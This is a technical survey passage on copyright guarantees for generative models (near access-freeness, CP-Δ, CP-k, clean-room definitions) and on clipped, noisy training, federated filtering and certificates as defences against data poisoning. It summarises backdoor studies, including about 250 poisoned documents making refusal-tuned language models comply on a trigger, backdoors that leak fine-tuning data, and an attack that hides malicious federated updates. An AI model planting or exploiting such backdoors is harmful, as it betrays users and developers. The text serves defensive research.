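Here p(y | x) is the probability that the model answers x with y, and safe_C is a comparison model trained without access to C. Each additional bit of k doubles the permitted ratio. Summing the inequality over all outputs substantially similar to C gives the same limit for the total probability of producing one of them. The proof works for any definition of similarity, so the developer doesn't have to choose one.

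With k = 10, the model can be up to 1,024 times as likely as the comparison model to produce a copy. If the comparison model would produce a certain page of a novel once in 10⁶⁰ tries, the model would produce it at most about once in 10⁵⁷ tries, which is still never in practice.

The inequality also holds when a user pastes a poem into the prompt and asks the model to repeat it, since the comparison model would repeat it too. Vyas and colleagues consider this reasonable, because nobody blames a word processor for the text a user pastes into it.

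Using a comparison model trained on everything except C would require an extra model for every protected work. Vyas and colleagues instead split the data into two halves and train one model on each, q₁ and q₂. If a work occurs in only one half, the model trained on the other half was not trained on it and can serve as its comparison model.

### CP-Δ: combining two models

The CP-Δ procedure (CP stands for copy protection) gives each output the smaller of its two probabilities, then rescales:

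p(y | x) = min{q₁(y | x), q₂(y | x)} / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of the smaller probabilities over all outputs. Suppose a prompt asks for a short poem and has only four possible answers. Poem A occurs in the first half of the training data, poem B occurs in the second half, and the other two poems are new.

| Output | q₁ | q₂ | Smaller value | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poem A | 40% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.18% |
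| Poem B | 0.1% | 40% | 0.1% | 0.18% |
| One new poem | 35% | 30% | 30% | 54.4% |
| Another new poem | 24.9% | 29.9% | 24.9% | 45.2% |

The smaller values add up to Z = 0.551. No output can therefore be more than 1/0.551 = 1.81 times as likely under the combined model as under q₁ or q₂, so k = 0.86. The model trained on poem A produces it 40% of the time, and the combined model 0.18%. For a real poem, the 0.1% would be far smaller. The more q₁ and q₂ agree on a prompt, the closer Z is to 1 and the stronger the guarantee.

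A second version of CP-Δ replaces the minimum with √(q₁q₂). It limits the average of log₂(p/q) over the model's outputs instead of the maximum, so it protects much less against a single unlikely copy. In the example, the average is guaranteed to be at most 1.3 bits, but the model still outputs poem A 3.1% of the time, 31 times as often as q₂ does. The minimum is the better choice for a developer worried about verbatim copies.

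Vyas and colleagues apply CP-Δ to language models one token at a time, because nobody can list every possible text. They trained two models with 350 million weights on separate parts of C4, a public collection of web text. The combined model predicted text slightly better than either model alone, with an error of 3.16 against 3.2, but they did not compare it with a single model trained on all the data. The average k per token was 7% of the average uncertainty about the next token. If that ratio held everywhere, the limit on the probability of a copy would shrink exponentially with the length of the passage. But the 7% comes from averages over ordinary training text, and k is probably largest in memorised passages, since the two models' predictions differ most there.

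### CP-k: rejecting suspicious outputs

CP-k works with any model p, including one trained on all the data:

1. Draw an output y from p.
2. Calculate the probability of y under p, q₁ and q₂.
3. If p(y | x) is more than 2^k times either of the other two, discard y and start again. Otherwise return it.

Suppose the full model gives poems A and B a probability of 20% each, and two new poems 33% and 27%. With a threshold of k = 1, the program discards poem A because 20% is 200 times the 0.1% that q₂ gives it, and it discards poem B for the same reason. It accepts both new poems, which make up 60% of its draws, so it needs 1.67 draws on average to produce a poem.

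Discarding some outputs makes the rest more likely, so the actual guarantee is k + log₂(1/ν), where ν is the share of draws accepted. In the example, this is 1 + 0.74 = 1.74. Lowering the threshold therefore does not always strengthen the guarantee. Chen, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) found in *Randomization Techniques to Mitigate the Risk of Copyright Infringement* that with a threshold of 1, k was still above 1 for most prompts.

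Vyas and colleagues tested CP-k on a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 plus many copies of two other pictures. The copies made up about 2% of the training set, and all copies of one picture were in one half of the set and all copies of the other picture in the other half. At a threshold of 500, CP-k discarded 3.5% of the outputs, and none of 2,000 accepted images was a copy of either picture.

The formal limit in this test is a factor of 2⁵⁰¹, but it may still offer some protection. Vyas and colleagues estimate that a model without access to a given CIFAR-10 image would produce it exactly with a probability of about 2⁻⁷⁶⁸⁰, so the limit would keep the protected model's probability below 2⁻⁷⁰⁰⁰. However, this covers only exact copies, and a court would also object to near copies, which are far more numerous.

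### How this differs from differential privacy

CP-Δ and CP-k change only the probabilities from which the program samples its outputs. They add no noise to the gradients, data, weights or inputs, so the only randomness is the ordinary sampling. They belong among the noise defences because, like DP-SGD, they are designed to prevent any single work from deciding what the model produces.

| | Near access-freeness | Differential privacy |
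|---|---|---|
| What the bound covers | One output at a time | The trained model, and so any number of outputs |
| Whose influence it limits | Protected works | Every training example |
| Source of the randomness | Ordinary sampling | Noise added during training |
| What a developer can release | Outputs only | The model itself |

A model whose weights store the whole training set violates differential privacy completely, but it can be near access-free as long as its outputs stay within the limit. Vyas and colleagues defend this weaker condition by pointing out that protecting copyright requires less than protecting privacy. A few bits of information can reveal a patient's diagnosis, but copyright does not cover single words or short phrases. Their argument concerns infringing outputs, so it would not have helped Suno with the finding on memorisation in the model.

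Differential privacy implies near access-freeness for a work that occurs in a single training example. Ignoring δ, a budget of ε gives k = ε/ln 2, or 2.9 bits for ε = 2. Chen and colleagues remark that the guarantees of Vyas and colleagues range from about 10 to 1,000, and that private training with such a loose budget might reduce accuracy no more than CP-Δ or CP-k. They compared the approaches on a network with 4 million weights that predicts the next word in posts from Stack Overflow, a programmers' forum. CP-Δ predicted 22.6% of the words correctly, compared with 22.2% for ordinary training on all the data, and they conclude that private training is significantly less accurate. The network is too small to be good evidence about current language models.

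### Ideas, popular works and repeated prompts

Copyright protects the expression in a work but not its ideas, facts or methods. Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues argue that differential privacy and near access-freeness are too strict because both also restrict a model's use of public-domain works and unprotected facts, and its fair use of protected works. VaultGemma's poor factual recall suggests that models do lose unprotected facts as a result. Near access-freeness is somewhat more lenient because it allows a few bits of influence, but Chen and colleagues object that it still limits every output, not just those that resemble the protected work.

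Elkin-Koren and colleagues also find both conditions too lenient when the protected expression in one work recurs in many others. If a work occurs in up to m training examples, the data must be split into m + 1 parts to guarantee that at least one part is free of it. A passage that occurs in 250 places would require 251 models, each trained on 0.4% of the data. A developer who could find every copy could put them all in one part and need only two models, but reviews, quotations and fan fiction make finding every copy very hard for a popular novel. Private training has the same difficulty, as the group rule shows.

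Missed copies also undermine the legal argument. If the comparison model has learned a passage from a fan site, closeness to that model is not evidence of independent creation. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann object that a defendant cannot avoid liability by showing that the same text was available to copy elsewhere.

Repeated prompting is a problem even with perfectly separated data, because the limit applies to each output on its own. Li, Shen and Kawaguchi (2024) report an amplification attack on text-to-image models in which a user who can only send prompts reliably obtains infringing images despite CP-k. Cohen (2026), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, calls this good but not conclusive evidence, because the version of CP-k tested differed from the original.

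### Verbatim copying within the bound

Cohen proves that a model can satisfy near access-freeness and still reveal its entire training set. In a simplified version of the argument, the comparison model answers every prompt with a random bit, so it has no access to any work. The deployed model, when asked for a particular bit of its training data, always returns the correct one. The comparison model returns the same bit half the time, so the ratio of the two probabilities is 2 and k is 1. A user can then recover the whole training set by asking for each bit in turn.

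A smaller k only slows the user down. At k = 0.1, the model may give the true bit with probability 2^0.1/2 = 53.6%. If it answers independently each time, the majority of 10,000 answers is almost certain to be right.

Another of Cohen's proofs, based on an observation by Thomas Steinke, shows that CP-Δ can fail on a single prompt. It assumes a training method whose models store each work under a description of its ideas and return the work whenever a prompt matches that description. Suppose q₁ has stored a poem and returns it with probability 1, while q₂ returns it with probability 10⁻³⁰. The smaller probability is 10⁻³⁰ for the poem and zero for every other output, so the sum of these, Z, is also 10⁻³⁰, and dividing by Z gives the poem a probability of 1. The theorem of Vyas and colleagues still holds, but for this prompt it gives k ≈ 100, which is large enough to permit the copy.

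No developer would train a model like this on purpose, but something similar could happen by accident if a program removes unlikely tokens before it combines the two models. Where q₁ has memorised a passage, the memorised token may be the only one left, and the combined model must then choose it. The program should therefore combine the models before removing unlikely tokens. It can also calculate Z for every token and stop when Z becomes very small. Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may still give useful protection in many natural settings.

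### Cohen's clean-room definition

Cohen's alternative covers everything the user does with the model, including writing any number of prompts and editing the results. It borrows the idea of a clean room from disputes over reverse engineering. In a clean room, a company's engineers work from a description of what a rival product does, without access to the product itself. Whatever they build is then their own work, even if it resembles the rival product.

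For a protected work c, the imaginary clean room is a model trained on the same data without c or anything derived from it. A user is β-blameless if, for every such work, their chance of producing something substantially similar to it in the clean room is at most β. The chance of matching protected works that were never in the data also counts towards β. A training method is (κ, β)-clean if every β-blameless user of the real model copies with a probability of at most κ. Someone who types a novel's opening pages into the prompt and asks for the rest may well copy in the clean room too, in which case the guarantee does not cover them.

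Differential privacy meets this definition provided that the data set is golden, meaning that at most one training example derives from any one protected work. A golden data set may contain a famous album cover or a parody of it, but not both. Licensing every item does not make a data set golden, because two licensed parodies can contain the same protected expression.

The proof is short. Removing a work from a golden data set changes at most one example, so differential privacy limits the real probability of copying that work to e^ε × β + δ. Adding this up over the N protected works in the data, plus β for the works outside it, gives

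κ = (e^ε × N + 1) × β + N × δ

With ε = 5, N = 200,000 and a negligible δ, someone writing a wedding toast who accepts a 10% risk of copying needs β ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁹. A novelist who accepts a one-in-a-billion risk needs β ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁷. (Cohen gives 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹⁵, apparently leaving out the factor e^ε.) Cohen conjectures that a careful user can reach about 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁹, and the lower value would be enough for the toast but not for the novel.

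Smaller data sets give more useful figures. For 20,000 works and ε = 1, a user with β = 10⁻⁹ has a risk of about 0.005%, as long as δ is small enough. Setting δ to 1/n^1.1, as is usual, would add 37 percentage points to the risk, because the formula multiplies δ by the number of works. Setting δ to 10⁻⁹ adds only 0.002 points.

Cohen thinks that building a golden data set of tens of thousands of items is feasible but expensive, and that building one large enough for pretraining is hopeless. That leaves private fine-tuning, but removing works from the fine-tuning data doesn't affect what the base model has already memorised. If the base model has memorised a novel and outputs it in response to an innocent prompt, it will also do so in the clean room. The innocent user then doesn't count as blameless, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply.

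Nobody, including the user, can check β either, so Cohen proposes a simpler rule for who pays when copying occurs. The provider pays if the copied work appears too often in the training data, which experts for both sides can examine.

### Randomisation beside licences and filters

Chen and colleagues propose using randomisation alongside measures that developers already use, such as licensing data, filtering prompts and checking outputs for recited text. A checker needs a threshold for how much similarity is too much, and courts have never agreed on one. Adding randomness could reduce the risk from outputs that pass the checks.

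"On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models" suggests three ways to obtain a smaller k than with CP-Δ or CP-k: raising the temperature, using randomised response (sometimes replacing the model's choice with a random one), and mixing the model's predictions with those of a differentially private model. In the paper's experiments, a higher temperature lowered the estimated k. The paper leaves the mixing to future work.

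Sampling at temperature T raises every token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results. Suppose a model has memorised a passage of 50 tokens and, at each step, assigns the correct token a probability of 99% and a single alternative 1%. At T = 1, it reproduces the passage 61% of the time. At T = 2, the correct token's probability falls to 91%, and the model reproduces the passage only 0.8% of the time. A user who tries 300 times still has a 92% chance of seeing it at least once. The higher temperature also makes ordinary answers more erratic.

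CP-Δ reduced recitation in their tests. They repeated 600 training samples 40 times each, then gave both models the first ten tokens of each sample. The protected model's continuations were further from the originals than the unprotected model's.

Chen and colleagues nevertheless doubt that k can serve as a measure of substantial similarity. Calculating k exactly for a sentence requires checking every possible sentence, so they estimate an average from random samples, which can miss a rare copy. A defendant could also choose whichever comparison model gives the lowest k, and a defendant with more money could train a better comparison model.

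They think retrieval models, which look up texts while answering, may offer more control, but retrieval has its own legal risks. According to *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), the CJEU's press release on Szpunar's opinion, a chatbot that retrieves press articles and reuses them in its answers can infringe the publishers' rights in certain circumstances.

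## Training on possibly poisoned data with clipped and noisy gradients

A developer who trains on text or images from the web cannot check every example, so some may be poisoned. Many defences against backdoors work by detecting the poisoned examples or the trigger. DP-SGD instead limits the influence of every example, so it does not require detection. How well this works depends mostly on how many examples are poisoned.

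### How poisoned examples add up

A poisoned example pairs a trigger with an output that a clean model is unlikely to produce, so its error is large and its gradient tends to be long. Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, measured this on small pictures of clothes. They put a white square on 1% of the pictures, labelled the altered pictures as coats, and continued training an already trained network with them added. At first, the gradients of the altered pictures were much longer than those of the other pictures and pointed in a different direction. These differences shrank as the network learned to connect the square with coats.

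Clipping cuts these long gradients down to the clipping norm C, so a poisoned example can push the weights no harder than a clean one may. But it does not limit how many examples push in the same direction. Suppose k poisoned examples do so. Each enters a batch with probability q, so over T steps it takes part about qT times, with a push of at most C each time. Together they can move the weights by up to kqTC, leaving aside the learning rate, which scales the noise equally. The noise in that direction has a standard deviation of σC in a single step. Because it is independent from step to step, it grows only to σC√T over the whole run. Measured in standard deviations of the noise, the combined push is thus at most

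k × q × √T / σ

With VaultGemma's settings (q = 1/24,500, T = 100,000 and σ = 0.614), this comes to 0.02 for a single sequence, which the noise easily hides. For 250 poisoned sequences it comes to 5.3, which the noise alone would almost never produce. This figure is an upper limit, because real gradients do not align perfectly and shrink once the model has learned the trigger. The noise could not be relied on to hide 250 poisoned sequences, but the calculation does not prove that they would plant a backdoor in VaultGemma.

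A text that occurs once is the case k = 1. Copies of a text add up in the same way as poisoned examples, but a developer can find and delete most copies before training. Poisoned examples may have nothing in common except the trigger, so a search for duplicates misses them. Noise that suppresses a backdoor also suppresses rare but legitimate subjects. If 250 documents describe an uncommon disease, their gradients share a direction too, and noise strong enough to suppress 250 poisoned documents will probably suppress much of what the model could have learned about the disease.

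### Clipping without noise

Hong and colleagues tested DP-SGD mainly on poisoning without a trigger. In the attack they considered most realistic, the attacker alters a training example almost invisibly and leaves its label correct, to make the model mislabel one particular test example. They tried up to 100 poisoned examples for each target, one at a time, and counted the attack as successful if any worked.

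On shopping records, the attack succeeded for 46.58% of the targets after ordinary training of a linear classifier. Clipping to a norm of 0.1, without noise, reduced this to 9.33%, and the classifier lost less than a tenth of its accuracy. On the pictures of clothes, clipping alone reduced the success rate to 1.33%, with a 4% relative loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, clipping alone reduced the success rate from 50% to 21%, but the network lost nearly half its accuracy. A setting that included noise gave the same success rate with an accuracy loss of only 15%.

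Clipping alone failed once the attacker could add several poisoned examples for the same target. On the shopping records, the attack's success rate stayed above 94% at every clipping norm, although the attacker needed an average of 5.4 examples at the tightest norm and 1.1 at the loosest. Adding noise with σ = 0.4 reduced the success rate to 7% and raised the number of examples needed to 27.5, but it also cut the classifier's accuracy by three quarters.

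Hong and colleagues attribute the failure to several poisoned examples falling into the same batch, where their clipped gradients add up. This is unlikely to be the main reason, because with 10,000 records in batches of 100, five poisoned records would usually land in five different batches. They would still push the weights in a similar direction one after another, and clipping doesn't stop these pushes from adding up over many steps.

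The stage at which DP-SGD was used also mattered. When Hong and colleagues took a classifier trained without DP-SGD and used DP-SGD only for the later training on poisoned data, an attack with a single poisoned example succeeded for 17.8% of the targets. When they used DP-SGD only for the original training, the rate was almost the same, 16.7%. With several poisoned examples allowed, however, the attack succeeded every time if DP-SGD was used only for the original training, compared with 61.6% if it was used only for the later training. A developer who can use DP-SGD at only one stage should therefore use it at the stage where the poisoned data may enter.

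Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023), in *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*, describe these results as unpromising for defending against backdoors. This somewhat overstates the evidence, since Hong and colleagues used the white squares only to study gradients and did not test whether DP-SGD removes such a trigger. But the tests with several poisoned examples do give the description some support, because a backdoor also relies on many examples.

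### Four defences against one image backdoor

Razmi and colleagues took a network already trained on ImageNet photographs and trained only its final layers on CIFAR-10. To plant the backdoor, they put a patch of 4 × 4 pixels in the corner of some images of one class, the base class, and relabelled them as another class, the target. In their default attack, they did this to half of the base class images. The undefended model had a clean accuracy of 91.2% and an attack success rate of 98.1%.

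They then poisoned only 10% of the base class, about 500 images or 1% of the training set. For each defence, they looked for the largest ε that kept the attack success rate at 1% or below.

| Defence | Largest ε | Clean accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALIBI (noisy labels) | 2 | 89.5% | 59 seconds |
| DP-SGD | 2 | 88.7% | 140 seconds |
| PATE without noise | no guarantee | 85.0% | 220 seconds |
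| LP-2ST (noisy labels) | 0.9 | 79.9% | 58 seconds |

DP-SGD thus removed the backdoor and lowered accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. Its formal guarantee cannot explain this, because under the group rule ε = 2 for one image becomes ε = 1,000 for 500 images. The training times are short because only the final layers were trained, and the differences in time would matter much more for a whole network.

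PATE, short for private aggregation of teacher ensembles, works in another way:

1. Divide the sensitive data into separate parts and train one model, a teacher, on each.
2. Show the teachers images from a public collection and let them vote on the label of each.
3. Add noise to the votes, and discard any image on which too few teachers agree.
4. Train a new model, the student, on the remaining images with the labels that won the vote.

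Only the student goes into use. One training example can affect only one teacher, and so only one vote, which the noise can hide.

With half of the base class poisoned, PATE gave the best combination of accuracy and protection of all the methods, even without noise. The protection came from splitting the data and from the threshold for agreement. For CIFAR-10, Razmi and colleagues used 200 teachers, each trained on only about 200 images, and required 180 votes. If the poisoned images were spread evenly, about ten of each teacher's images carried the patch, so practically every teacher had poisoned data. Only some teachers would have learned the trigger, so they would have disagreed on an image with the patch, and it would have been discarded for having too few votes. Teachers are more likely to agree on ordinary images. The argument is simpler when very few examples are poisoned, because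 five of them can corrupt at most five of the 200 teachers. Some provable defences build on this limit.

Noise on the votes also makes the labels of ordinary images less accurate. At a noise level of 175 votes, the privacy budget was still ε = 4 because the student needed labels for so many images. If 175 is the standard deviation, as in the usual form of PATE, then with ten classes even a unanimous vote among the 200 teachers would produce the right label only about 39% of the time.

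PATE lost its lead under the lighter attack, where DP-SGD and ALIBI kept more accuracy and took less time. PATE trains each teacher on a small share of the data, which lowers accuracy even when the threat is small. It also needs public images similar to the private ones.

### Adding noise to the labels

ALIBI and LP-2ST provide label privacy, a weaker form of differential privacy in which two data sets count as neighbours only if they differ in the label of one example. Label privacy does not protect the images. Since only the labels need noise, training does not require a separate gradient for each example and is about as fast as usual.

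LP-2ST is based on randomised response, which sometimes replaces a label with another one at random. With ten classes, the true label survives with probability

e^ε / (e^ε + 9)

or 21% at ε = 0.9, while each of the other labels appears 9% of the time. The method first trains a model on part of the data with these noisy labels. For the rest of the data, that model proposes the most likely labels, and the random choice is limited to them. ALIBI instead writes each label as a list with a 1 for the right class and a 0 for every other, and adds Laplace noise to the entries once. During training, it repeatedly uses Bayes' rule to estimate the true label from the noisy list.

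Razmi and colleagues expected label noise to break the link between the trigger and the target class. The correction steps probably help too. A model that has not yet learned the trigger assigns a low probability to the target label for an image of the base class, so a correction based on its predictions would tend to discard the attacker's label along with the random errors.

The defence depends on the attacker having changed a label, so it should do little against the attack Hong and colleagues tested, in which the poisoned examples keep their correct labels. It also has no obvious equivalent in language model pretraining, where the target at each position is the next token of the text itself. Razmi and colleagues found both label methods less stable than DP-SGD and averaged their results over ten training runs.

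### What each setting of DP-SGD contributes

More noise lowered both the attack success rate and the clean accuracy in the CIFAR-10 tests. The trade-off between the two depended on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. At the same noise multiplier, plain gradient descent resisted the backdoor better but lost slightly more accuracy than RMSProp, which adapts the step size for each weight.

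With a noise multiplier of 5.6, accuracy and attack success rose and fell with no steady trend as the clipping norm changed, and the pattern differed between learning rates. With a low learning rate and a small clipping norm, the model did poorly on ordinary images but the backdoor still worked. Razmi and colleagues suspect that the model can then hardly learn what normal images look like but still learns the patch, which is conspicuous and always the same. A developer who does not know the attack cannot tune the norm against it, and cannot take low accuracy as a sign that the noise has removed a backdoor.

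The number of poisoned examples had the clearest effect. At ε = 1, DP-SGD and both label methods stopped the attack almost completely when 10% or less of the base class carried the patch, but they lowered accuracy by about ten points. With more poisoned images, the attack success rate rose while clean accuracy barely changed. When half of the base class was poisoned, DP-SGD gave its best results at ε = 0.5.

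These dependencies may explain why earlier studies disagreed. Jagielski and Oprea argued in 2021 that differential privacy is not itself a defence against poisoning and that the benefit of DP-SGD might come from settings other than the noise. The results on single poisoned examples support them, since clipping provided most of the protection. Noise did help against several poisoned examples, but it reduced accuracy substantially. Hong and colleagues attribute part of this loss to DP-SGD adding the same amount of noise throughout training, although gradients shrink as the model learns. They suggest scaling the noise to the average gradient length of the previous pass, but did not test this. It would give up the privacy guarantee, which a developer who cares only about poisoning could accept.

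### Backdoors in language models

Language models are harder to defend because an attacker needs so few poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues showed that about 250 documents plant a backdoor in models of very different sizes. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests, using poisoned data that taught it to comply when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service gave a similar result.

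Souly and colleagues also varied how many poisoned examples they put in each poisoned batch. With more per batch, the attack needed more poisoned examples in total. They suspect that a model has to take a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data to learn the behaviour. If so, a few poisoned examples in each of many batches are enough, and limiting each example's effect on each step leaves most of the attack intact.

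Further training on clean text only slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. In these tests, the backdoors from pretraining did not survive later fine-tuning for use as an assistant. Earlier work at Anthropic found that backdoors can survive such fine-tuning, particularly in larger models, so a developer cannot rely on it to remove them.

The study did not test DP-SGD, and few others have tested it against a backdoor in a language model. The most direct test is by Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025), in *Amulet*, a software library for measuring how a defence against one risk affects others. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B with LoRA on 67,349 sentences from film reviews to classify them as positive or negative. Some of the sentences contained a meaningless trigger word and were given the attacker's label. They repeated each setting five times.

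| Poisoned sentences | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, ε = 8 | Attack success, ε = 1 | Clean accuracy, ε = 8 | Clean accuracy, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% | 94.4% | 90.3% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% | 94.2% | 90.1% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% | 94.1% | 89.5% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% | 93.8% | 88.1% |

Without poisoning or noise, clean accuracy was 95.8%. With 67 poisoned sentences, DP-SGD with ε = 8 removed nearly the whole backdoor and kept clean accuracy within two points of that baseline, but with 3,367 it removed almost none of the backdoor. A developer who tested the defence at only one of these levels would badly misjudge it.

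Tightening the privacy budget from ε = 8 to ε = 1 never lowered the attack success rate by more than five points, which was too little to justify losing another four to six points of accuracy. Clipping may account for much of the protection at both budgets, but Waheed and colleagues report no run with clipping alone to test this. The lowest attack success rates may make the backdoor look weaker than it was, because the model's mistakes probably leaned towards the class the attacker didn't want. At ε = 1 with 67 poisoned sentences, it misclassified about 10% of ordinary sentences but assigned only 2% of triggered ones to the attacker's class.

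Waheed and colleagues relate the pattern to a theorem of Ma and colleagues, under which an attacker must change at least (1/ε) × ln τ records to reduce the penalty for failure by a factor of τ. The theorem predicts that protection weakens as poisoned records accumulate, but the protection it guarantees fades at far fewer records than the protection seen in the experiment. At ε = 1, seven records are enough to allow a reduction by a factor of 1,000, and at ε = 8 a single record allows a factor of nearly 3,000. No guarantee covers the protection observed at 67 sentences, or the protection that Noor and colleagues observed in their fine-tuning tests for details repeated 50 times.

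The thresholds also differ between tasks. With 1% of the training set poisoned, the attack was still at half strength on the film reviews at ε = 1, but it was harmless on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2. This may be because the image network's lower layers were frozen and could not adapt to the patch, while LoRA can adjust layers throughout a language model.

Two further studies concern language models that reach the developer with a backdoor designed to leak the fine-tuning data. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) reports that using DP-SGD during fine-tuning sharply reduced how much text an attacker could recover from a Llama 3.1 8B model, even with a very loose privacy budget of ε = 100. The noise prevented the model from memorising the new data, so an attacker could extract little through the backdoor. The paper still describes the defence as far from practical because it lowers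 the model's quality and raises the cost of training.

In *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026), the attacker tampers with the code that comes with a model. DP-SGD at ε = 4 reduced the attack success rate to zero but also removed more than half of what the model had gained from fine-tuning. Malicious code could also detect DP-SGD and switch it off, so noise in training is of little use unless the developer trusts the software that adds it.

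No published experiment appears to have trained a language model from scratch with DP-SGD on text that contained a backdoor. Waheed and colleagues tested a binary classifier, and a backdoor that changes what a model writes could need more or fewer examples. Souly and colleagues used 250 documents, which is between the 67 sentences that DP-SGD suppressed and the 673 that half succeeded, but the models, tasks and training differ too much to predict the result from these numbers. Auditors plant backdoors on purpose to check a claimed ε, and they rely on those backdoors getting through the noise.

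### Clipping and noise in federated learning

In federated learning, participants such as phones or hospitals train copies of a model on their own data and send only the resulting updates to a server, which averages them into a shared model. An attacker who controls some participants can alter both their training data and the updates they send. Without a limit on the size of updates, one participant could send an update large enough to outweigh all the others.

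The server can prevent this by clipping each update to a length of at most C before averaging. With 30 participants in a round, one participant can move the average by at most C/30. Six malicious participants who agree on a direction can move it by C/5, and can do so again whenever they take part. The server adds noise to the average to mask the remaining influence. Participants take the place of the training examples in DP-SGD, and the accumulation over rounds is the same.

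Early versions of this defence set the amount of noise by trial and error. *FLAME* (2021) proposes a way to calculate it, and reduces how much the server needs by adding two steps before the noise:

1. Group the updates by direction and discard those that deviate strongly from the rest.
2. Clip the remaining updates to a length that adapts during training.
3. Average them and add noise.

The first step removes updates that would change the model's behaviour most, and the second shrinks any that the attacker has enlarged. The noise then only has to counter malicious updates that resemble honest ones in both direction and length. The paper warns that combining the three techniques without adjusting them to each other can leave the backdoor in place or damage the model.

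Later defences have mostly improved the filter. FreqFed compares updates in the frequency domain, MESAS combines six statistical measures, and FLShield has participants test candidate models on their own data and vote. All three depend on malicious updates looking different from honest ones.

Noise can remove that difference if the participants add it themselves, which they may do to hide their data from the server. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with six defences that included FLAME, FreqFed, MESAS and FLShield. Every honest participant trained with DP-SGD at ε = 1, and a fifth of the participants in each round were malicious. When the malicious participants also added noise, their backdoor became much weaker, but the defences could no longer pick out their updates. When they left the noise out, the backdoor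 recovered and the defences worked much better.

Li and colleagues built an attack that exploits this masking effect. Across four data sets, it succeeded 90.3% of the time on average against the six defences at a moderate privacy budget. All the countermeasures they tried reduced accuracy or privacy, and none worked in every setting. A server that needs to detect malicious updates should therefore not rely on the participants' own noise for protection, especially since it cannot check that they added any.

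Li and colleagues also recommend measuring the retention rate, the share of submitted updates that pass the filter, separately for honest and malicious participants. The attack success rate can be low because the filter removes mainly malicious updates or because it rejects nearly all updates. In the second case, honest participants' data has little influence on the model, and the defence will probably fail once someone loosens the filter to restore accuracy.

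None of this protects participants from the server. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* proves limits on what a few malicious participants can achieve, but such limits assume an honest server. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) examines a server that reconstructs participants' data from their updates and uses it to plant a backdoor in a question-answering model. When participants applied clipping and noise, the reconstruction became less accurate and the model less useful, but the backdoor still worked.

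## Proving that a backdoor cannot change a prediction

Experiments with DP-SGD show how well it defended against particular attacks, but a later attacker may find a better one. A certificate, by contrast, is a proof that no attack up to a stated size could have changed the prediction for a given input, whatever trigger the attacker chose.

### What a certificate covers

A certificate shows that a model trained on poisoned data makes the same prediction for an input as it would have made without the attack. It does not show that the prediction is right. Researchers therefore usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that are certified against an attack of a given size. If certified accuracy is 60% against ten poisoned examples, no choice of ten could have caused an error on those 60% of inputs. The remaining inputs may be safe too,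 but the proof does not cover them.

The size of an attack can mean the number of poisoned examples, the number of altered pixels or the strength of the alteration, and a certificate for one of these measures may guarantee little about the others. A certificate also does not show whether a backdoor exists. It covers only the data used in the certified stage of training, so it does not cover a backdoor in a pretrained model that the developer starts from.

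### Randomised smoothing on inputs

Randomised smoothing means taking the majority prediction over many noisy copies of an input or training set. Researchers first used it against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that an ordinary network misclassifies them. A program makes many copies of an image, adds different Gaussian noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common class.

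Suppose the top class wins with probability p₁ and the runner-up has probability p₂. An attacker who changes the image by a length d (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes) shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by d/σ standard deviations. Whatever the network computes, this shift cannot lower the probability of the top class below

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − d/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian value lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse function. The runner-up can rise at most to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₂) + d/σ). The top class therefore stays ahead as long as

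d < (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

The right-hand side is the certified radius. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, it is 0.64.

This proof holds for any network, including one with a backdoor. But it only shows that the same network makes the same prediction for the clean and triggered images when the trigger is within the radius, and an attacker can choose a trigger whose norm exceeds it. For the proof to cover the poisoned examples' effect on the network, noise must also be added to the training set.

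### RAB

Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, treat training and prediction as one long calculation whose input is the training set. Their algorithm for neural networks works as follows:

1. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every training image.
2. Train a network on the noisy images.
3. Compute a hash of the finished model file, a number that depends on the whole file, and use it to generate one fixed noise pattern for that network.
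4. Repeat the first three steps N times with fresh noise.
5. Give every network the test image plus that network's own noise pattern, and count the votes.
6. Calculate a lower limit for p₁ and an upper limit for p₂ from the counts, with a small allowance for error (0.1% in the experiments).
7. Return the winning class if the certified radius covers the assumed trigger, and otherwise give no answer.

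The third step is necessary because networks trained only on noisy images do badly on clean ones. The noise pattern depends only on the network, so it counts as part of the network and the proof still holds. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the third step raised certified accuracy at small radii from about 20% to about 80%.

A trigger of length ‖δ‖ in r training images shifts the training set, read as one long list of pixel values, by √r × ‖δ‖. The condition becomes

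‖δ‖ < (σ / 2√r) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

Weber and colleagues tested triggers of length 0.1. The table gives their results for a one-pixel trigger. The last two columns count only triggered images that fooled an ordinary network, so that network would score 0% in them.

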